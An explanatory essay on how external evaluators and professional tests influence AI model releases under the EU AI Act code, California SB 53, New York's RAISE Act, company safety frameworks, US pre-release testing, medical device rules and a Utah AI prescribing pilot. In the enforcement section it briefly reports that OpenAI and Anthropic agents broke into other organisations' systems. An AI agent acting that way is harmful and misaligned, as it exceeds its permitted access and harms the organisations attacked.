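The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. The people who drafted the code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

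The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces those rules. Before a company puts a model on the market, both its own staff and independent evaluators must evaluate it. The independent evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and suitable information security. A virology department that has never tested a model probably wouldn't qualify alone, but it could work with an organisation such as SecureBio.

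The company's own evaluation teams must also combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. The code gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD or comparable research record, having designed a recognised test for the risk, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A working biologist could therefore join such a team without a background in AI.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. This exemption would usually cover a cheaper, weaker version of a leading model, which is sensible, but the company makes the comparison itself.

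The other exception applies if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as a sufficient search. A company that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A company could plausibly rely on it in chemistry, where few outside groups seem to build tests for AI models.

The code does not guarantee most professions a role in testing. Companies always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other possible risks, and the code's examples include major accidents and threats to public mental health. If a lab decided that its model's effect on suicidal users was a systemic risk, it would need outside evaluators for that too. But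 a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, which rules out harms such as a missed tax deadline. The lab is the first to judge whether a risk meets these criteria.

### What European regulators learn about a release

The code also requires the lab to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The lab must explain how it decided to proceed, and whether and how outside evaluators' input informed that decision. System cards rarely include this explanation, which is the best evidence that a lab considered a test in its decision and didn't only report it. The lab must also justify any absence of outside evaluators and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. By contrast, Reed and colleagues found no example questions in the three public reports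 they examined in 2025.

The public sees much less. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, commits a company only to publishing summaries of these reports "as necessary". A biologist who built a test might never learn what a lab concluded from it, even if the AI Office knows.

Labs that sign the code must define in advance how much risk they will accept, normally as measurable levels of capability, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds those limits. The limits are binding, but each lab sets its own, and an outside evaluator's score is only one of the things the lab considers.

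After release, the lab must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The lab can't train on their questions without permission or retaliate against those who follow the code's rules of conduct. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms would remove several obstacles for outside specialists, but they cover only evaluators whom the lab has accepted to study systemic risks, and not, for example, a hospital that tests a public chatbot on its own initiative.

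### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so specialists the lab did not choose could test its model.

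The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered "external evaluation", security and the monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

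On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The inquiry shows that the Commission is interested in outside testing, but there is no public sign yet that it has made a lab use a particular specialist's test.

The office may struggle to check the quality of many tests. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

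Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models. However, under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, a model's life begins with its main training run. If the exemption does apply, the office may have little control over how a lab runs its early tests. It could presumably still ask whether outsiders took part, because the lab must send it a report before the model goes on the market.

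### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

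Unlike the European code, SB 53 requires disclosure but not an outside test, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. Its advantage is that the disclosure must be public.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's framework, but it still excludes most professional mistakes. If a model gave 60 patients the wrong dose in 60 separate conversations, this would probably not count as a single incident. The law also covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with weapons.

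The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because a promise to consult experts "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to have three chemists test every model. The law does make it harder for a company to quietly abandon a clear promise, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for supporting it.

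New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on companies to describe and follow their own procedures. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

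### How companies write outside input into their procedures

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The framework sorts models into tiers by their abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also covers sabotage and loss of control, and describes how the company reduces each risk.

Together with the law, this gives outside input a place in Anthropic's process. The company has to describe how it uses third parties, follow that description, and publish how far they took part in assessing each new model. It still chooses the evaluators and decides what their results mean. Anthropic names the British and American government institutes and METR as organisations that have tested its models, none of which represents a profession. SB 53 doesn't require the company to commission the third-party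 tests for CB-2 that the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends.

Anthropic keeps its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separate from its compliance framework. This lets the company promise more in the policy than the law requires. The policy has a section on external review that covers how to select reviewers, when they get access and what their review contains. But the state can fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, while breaking the voluntary policy would probably damage only its reputation. Specialists can therefore rely more on a promise to consult them if it is in the compliance framework.

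METR's template shows how little a company might promise. In the August 2025 version, the summary of the decision-making process reads "Independent external assessment may inform decisions". METR warns that the template doesn't represent its recommendations, so the wording is evidence only of what METR thought a company could write.

Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. It was often unclear who could veto a decision. A company could easily receive a worrying result from an outside specialist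 and have nobody with a clear duty to challenge the launch.

These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company's practices may be better than its document. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 policy. The median governance score was 20%, but a company could reach 75% just by adopting the best governance practice found at any of the twelve.

Anthropic (2026) proposes stronger rules than either state has passed. It recommends that governments require large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report and state any disagreement. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. In one version of the proposal, the agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, which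 would make the outside evaluation nearly binding. However, the proposal covers biological but not chemical weapons, so chemists might have even less influence than they do now. Anthropic also concedes that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet.

### Testing by the US government before release

The federal government has intervened in releases more directly than either state. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

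According to that analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No outside specialist's test is known to have had as large an effect. But it is unclear how much test results influenced either step, or whether specialists outside the government were involved.

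The US government's main testing body for commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. When the department renamed the center in 2025, it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities. These are close to the subjects in the labs' own safety frameworks, so doctors and lawyers have no obvious way to get their tests used through the center.

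In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose details of the arrangement. Officials could name the fields they test and the kinds of experts they consult without revealing test questions. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a biologist's finding affected a release or officials acted for other reasons.

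### When a medical product needs clinical evidence

Medical device law, by contrast, depends on what a product is for. In the United States, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from evidence such as the product's label, advertising and company statements. Congress has exempted some software, including many general wellness tools and some tools that support health professionals who can check the basis for a recommendation. The exemption for professionals' tools doesn't cover software that advises patients.

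The evidence a medical device needs depends on its risk. Companies can sell most low-risk devices without FDA review. They usually have to show that a moderate-risk device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often doesn't require a new clinical study. A new high-risk device normally needs clinical data. The EU requires some form of clinical evaluation for every device, though a company can sometimes rely on published studies of an equivalent product.

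Doctors' judgements can decide whether a product goes on sale under these rules. If a company wanted to sell software that finds broken wrists on X-rays, regulators would probably expect it to compare the software's answers with radiologists'. If the software missed too many fractures, the company couldn't sell it for that purpose. No lab's safety framework gives a doctors' test comparable force.

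A general chatbot can avoid this because its maker can say it has no medical purpose. If a company sells a language model as a tool that tells patients whether their chest pain is an emergency, the intended use is plainly medical. A lab could sell the same model as a general assistant, and many people might still ask it about their chest pain. Similarly, under European law, general-purpose software doesn't become a medical device merely because people use it in health care.

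OpenAI's disclaimer about ChatGPT Health therefore matters legally, not only as a warning to users. It may not settle the question, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes its product. A chatbot built specifically for health is also harder to describe as a general-purpose product than ordinary ChatGPT is.

The distinction is reasonable, because without it regulators might have to approve search engines and medical textbooks. But a chatbot, unlike a textbook, gives advice about one person's symptoms. If a company applied to sell an emergency-assessment tool that did as badly on emergencies as ChatGPT Health did in the Mount Sinai test, regulators would be unlikely to ignore the result. ChatGPT Health reached its users without a similar review.

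The EU's AI Act will require companies to meet standards for high-risk AI, including demonstrating that it is accurate, but it doesn't require members of the relevant profession to write the tests. The requirements will cover some AI in medical devices and some that courts, employers and schools use. The EU has postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

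### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A state can also regulate the professional act itself. Normally only licensed professionals can prescribe drugs, so a company needs special permission for its software to do it. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages of oversight in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

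The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that physicians have seen at least one instance of an error the system makes once in 500 patients. It assumes that the system makes one decision per patient, that physicians review every decision up to the 500th patient, and that they recognise the error when they see it.

| Patients | Physician's role | Chance of having seen the error by the end of the stage |
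|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 18% |
| 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 63% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

For the first 100 patients, the physician's judgement is binding because no prescription goes out without it. The physicians are also testing the system on real cases, so the test doesn't rely on a written exam resembling practice. From the 101st patient, a physician can correct a mistake only after the decision. Later, when physicians review only a sample of cases, a mistake outside the sample may never be corrected. If the weekly sample contained 20 patients, physicians would take 25 weeks on average to come across a one-in-500 error.

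The small numbers are reasonable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. They would be far too small for a drug such as warfarin, where one bad prescription in 500 could kill someone. Besides setting the number of patients, a regulator has to decide how many errors, and of what kind, would keep the system at its current stage.

Labs could use a similar staged release for products that give professional advice. For example, OpenAI could release a new health feature to a few thousand users, have doctors review a sample of the answers, and expand access only if the rate of serious errors they found stayed below a published limit. Doctors approve every answer at the start of the Utah pilot, but a chatbot has too many users for that.

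### Evaluations in place of standards

Some of these laws rely on there being agreed ways to test a model. For example, SB 53 requires companies to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Many professions do not yet have an agreed standard for AI.

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that companies and governments treat evaluations as standards. A formal standard is technical, but it also depends on consensus and subject experts, usually under a recognised body. In other industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, someone publishes an evaluation, and companies and policymakers start to treat its score as the standard.

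This moves authority from a profession to whoever built the test. OpenAI's virology threshold of 31%, for example, comes from the scores of 36 people, and no association of virologists agreed that a model becomes dangerous at that score. A company can also choose among competing tests, since there is no consensus on which is right. Abdu and Jacobs give the bar exam as a familiar example of a misleading score, because passing it isn't the same as practising law.

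Having practitioners write a test only partly answers this criticism. They supply subject expertise, but a few dozen doctors recruited by a lab can't speak for their profession, let alone for patients. The European code came from a broader process, in which independent experts led the drafting over nine months with feedback from companies, civil society and other specialists. Yet the code mostly leaves the choice of tests and acceptable scores to the labs.

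Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that companies have also used funding and committee seats to steer formal standards. Since around the 1980s, small groups of firms have written standards quickly by leaving out other interested parties. A standards committee dominated by AI labs could produce a worse test than an independent group of pharmacists would.

The strongest argument for using evaluations is that they can be written faster than formal standards. An international standard commonly takes about three years to write, while models overtook the experts on SecureBio's virology test within about a year of its publication. A standards committee that had started on the same questions in 2025 would still be working on them after the test had lost much of its value. Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI for a similar reason: the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready.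 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and argued for funding better measurement. Abdu and Jacobs object that this argument can delay regulation and keep industry experts in charge of it.

It seems right to use evaluations before formal standards exist, because models are already on the market. But the need for speed is mainly a reason to keep specific questions out of a standard. A profession could still agree on how to write and run a test, since that procedure changes much more slowly. A pharmacists' association, for example, could decide which drug interactions a health chatbot must always catch, what error rate is tolerable, and how to recruit the people who check the answers. A smaller panel could then replace the questions every few months without reopening the standard. The association would need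 money for the panel, and a regulator would have to require labs to put their models through the test.
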